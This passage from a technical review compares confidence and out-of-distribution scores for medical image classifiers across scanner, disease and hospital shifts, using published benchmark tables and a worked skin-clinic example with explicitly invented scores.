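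| Score | New scanner, same cancer | New cancer, new equipment or stain | New cancer, same equipment and stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.4% | 55.5% | 56.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.0% | 63.5% | 56.9% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 58.6% | 65.3% | 58.1% |
| ViM | 59.7% | 65.2% | 56.3% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 99.2% | 99.5% | 72.6% |

When only the cancer changed, the scores that use the last layer's features lost almost all of their lead over MSP. The all-layers distance fell from over 99% to 73%. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute its strength to the network's early layers, which respond to edges, shapes and colours, and so to changes of scanner or stain. A hospital could use this score to detect changes in its equipment, but would get much less protection against unfamiliar diseases than the 96% average suggests.

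Distance-based detectors can also miss harmful changes in equipment. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that subtle differences in how a hospital acquires its images can lower accuracy without triggering these detectors.

### Catching wrong diagnoses

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) asked how well a score detects a classifier's wrong labels, whatever their cause. They applied the FD-Shifts approach to chest X-rays, close-up photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. They simulated a change of clinic by holding one clinic's images out of training, and a change of disease by holding out certain types of lesion or nodule.

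The table gives AURC as a percentage, so lower is better. It includes ConfidNet and the learned confidence of DeVries and Taylor.

| Score | Skin, no shift | Skin, new clinic | Skin, new lesion types | X-ray, new hospital | Lung, new nodule types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.54 | 0.80 | 49.3 | 23.1 | 12.1 |
| MSP, averaged over dropout | 0.54 | 0.80 | 49.3 | 22.1 | 11.5 |
| ConfidNet | 0.58 | 0.81 | 51.1 | 22.8 | 15.7 |
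| Learned confidence | 0.80 | 0.88 | 45.5 | 23.5 | 20.2 |

No advanced score consistently beat MSP. The learned confidence was better on new types of skin lesion but much worse on new types of lung nodule. It ranked first for one skin clinic and did poorly for another. Averaging MSP over repeated runs with dropout gave the best results overall, though it changed nothing on skin lesions.

Other medical studies also found softmax hard to beat at detecting errors on familiar images. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine scores across six types of imaging, and none consistently beat a simple softmax score. It also found that better OOD detection did not necessarily improve error detection. In *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification*, ordinary softmax had the best average error detection on clean images. On corrupted images the differences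 were not significant, but five training runs per method were too few for the tests to reach significance.

Bungert and colleagues did not test distances between features, so their results don't contradict those of Gutbrod and colleagues. The two studies also evaluate confidence scores differently. Suppose a skin clinic buys a new camera and the classifier still labels its images correctly. A confidence score does better on OpenMIBOOD if it flags those images, but worse on AURC if it ranks them below wrong predictions.

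A classifier with error rate $e$ has an AURC of at least about $e^2/2$, even if its confidence score ranks every error below every correct prediction. The skin-lesion classifier's AURC of 0.80% at the new clinics therefore means that it mislabelled at most about 13% of their images. A score that rejected every image from a new clinic could have a perfect AUROC for detecting the shift, yet at least about 87% of the images it rejected would have been classified correctly. In the microscopy task, by contrast, MSP's AURC rose from 13% to 32% on new batches of images, so there was more reason to distrust shifted images.

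Gutbrod and colleagues argue that new equipment should be flagged because medical training data is often scarce, which makes it hard to build a classifier that works on every scanner. That is a good reason to stop and check a classifier whose accuracy on the new equipment is unknown, but it no longer applies once someone has measured the accuracy and found it adequate.

### Moving thresholds to another hospital

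Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital. They tested the networks at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made a separate yes-or-no decision about each of 12 findings, such as fluid in the lungs. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence as the distance between a finding's logit and its decision threshold.

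Confidence separated true from false findings, among those the networks reported as present, with an AUROC of only 61% to 69%. It was still useful, and the most reliable signal tested. With one network, 57% of the reported findings in Hanoi were false, and keeping only the more confident half lowered that to 42%.

The thresholds transferred badly. At Stanford, the same network ranked X-rays for oedema, a build-up of fluid, with an AUROC of 83%. But with the threshold set at the training hospital, it detected less than 1% of the cases at Stanford, compared with 42% at the training hospital. These thresholds are used to give a yes-or-no answer, but a rejection threshold on the same outputs could fail in the same way. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on a local sample before use.

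They also tried combining confidence with an internal signal that measured how strongly the network's evidence for a finding was concentrated in the chest. This never raised AUROC by more than about one point at any hospital. Concentrated evidence was slightly more common among errors at the training hospital, but more common among correct findings in Hanoi. For one network, the weight learned at the training hospital therefore had the wrong sign in Hanoi and made error detection worse. A combined score can need local checking even when each of its parts is easy to compute.

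### Three images at a skin clinic

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier with two classes, "mole" and "melanoma", trained on images from one camera. The clinic rejects a prediction if its MSP is below 0.80 or if the image's feature distance exceeds that of 98% of familiar images. The scores below are made up.

| Image | Label given | MSP | Familiar images with a smaller distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
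| Ambiguous mole | Melanoma | 0.56 | 60% | Rejected for low confidence |
| Clear mole, new camera | Mole | 0.97 | 99.9% | Rejected as unfamiliar |
| Carcinoma, a disease not in training | Mole | 0.91 | 93% | Accepted |

MSP flags the ambiguous mole, which a dermatologist should examine. The distance doesn't flag it, because the training set contains many similar lesions. On images from the new camera, the distance gives a false alarm, while MSP correctly accepts the label.

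The carcinoma is the most dangerous case, and it passes both tests. It looks enough like a mole to get a confident label, and the familiar camera adds little to its distance. The distance test is still more likely to catch it. If the clinic lowered the distance limit from the 98th percentile of familiar images to the 90th, the test would reject the carcinoma, but it would also reject 10% of familiar images instead of 2%.

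A false rejection takes up a specialist's time and makes the patient wait, whereas accepting the carcinoma as a mole could delay cancer treatment. If the clinic takes 1,000 familiar images a month and each review takes three minutes, the stricter limit adds 80 reviews, or four hours of work. The extra work is probably justified if it catches even one more carcinoma.

Reviewing rejected images from the new camera is a less efficient use of a dermatologist's time. If the camera produces 500 images a month, the classifier labels 95% of them correctly and the distance test rejects them all, a dermatologist spends 25 hours to find 25 errors. Patients with urgent lesions may have to wait behind hundreds of harmless moles. As Gutbrod and colleagues point out, false alarms also make a system less usable, and most of a clinic's images are familiar.

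The clinic should therefore deal with the camera as a whole instead of reviewing its images one by one forever. Staff could label a sample of the new images, check the classifier's accuracy on them, and then add them to the reference set used to compute the distance. *Automatic dataset shift identification* (2024) proposes a method that could help staff tell whether the images look different, the mix of diseases has changed, or both. It combines the classifier's outputs with features from a separately trained network.

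A confidence threshold is more likely to be enough for the ambiguous mole. *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* examined the most confident errors of a bone-lesion classifier with three classes. None had a confidence above 0.78, so sending every case below 0.80 to a person would have caught all of them. However, the threshold was based on those same errors, and the images were not a new kind of input.

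Renaming the classes "benign" and "malignant" would give the carcinoma a correct label, but the classifier might still misclassify it. Bungert and colleagues used these two classes when they held out certain lesion types. The held-out benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data. MSP's AURC was 49%, which means that about half the accepted labels were wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage.

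### What few classes explain and what the images explain

With two classes, MSP, entropy and the logit margin rank every image in the same order, so MSP and entropy gave identical results on Bungert and colleagues' skin and lung tasks. In OpenMIBOOD, MSP and two variants all scored 53.50% on the near-OOD brain scans. Developers of a two-class system can't improve on MSP by switching to another function of the probabilities.

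With few classes, probability also has less room to spread across classes, which is the problem the maximum logit helps with on ImageNet. In OpenMIBOOD, the maximum logit was less than a point better than MSP on tumour cells and worse on the other two benchmarks.

But the number of classes can't explain why MSP was near chance. The surgery classifier has seven classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, yet Kalita and Singh measured an AUROC of 85% for MSP on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the near OOD set. The medical classifiers were less accurate and had far less training data (about 860 scans for the brain classifier, compared with 50,000 images in CIFAR-10), and either difference could weaken MSP.

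Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based scores have an advantage on medical images because these images vary less than those in ImageNet. The standard deviation of pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.15 for the tumour and surgery images and 0.23 for ImageNet. If the features of familiar images also vary less, a change of scanner stands out more clearly against them. This fits the near-perfect detection of new scanners. They also suggest the small number of classes as an explanation, but they offer both as starting points for research and did not test either separately.

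Kalita and Singh provide a partial comparison for error detection. They used the same four pretrained convolutional networks on four sets of images and trained only a new last layer for each. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors.

| Images | Classes | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.3% | 79.4% |
| STL-10, everyday objects | 10 | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Natural scenes | 6 | 89.2% | 68.6% |
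| Retinal scans | 4 | 77.8% | 76.7% |

MSP beat energy on all four, so its advantage at catching errors extends to these medical images. But its lead was largest with six classes and smallest with four, so the number of classes alone doesn't determine the size of the lead. The retinal classifiers were about 63% accurate, compared with about 92% for scenes, and this difference in difficulty may matter as much as the type of image.
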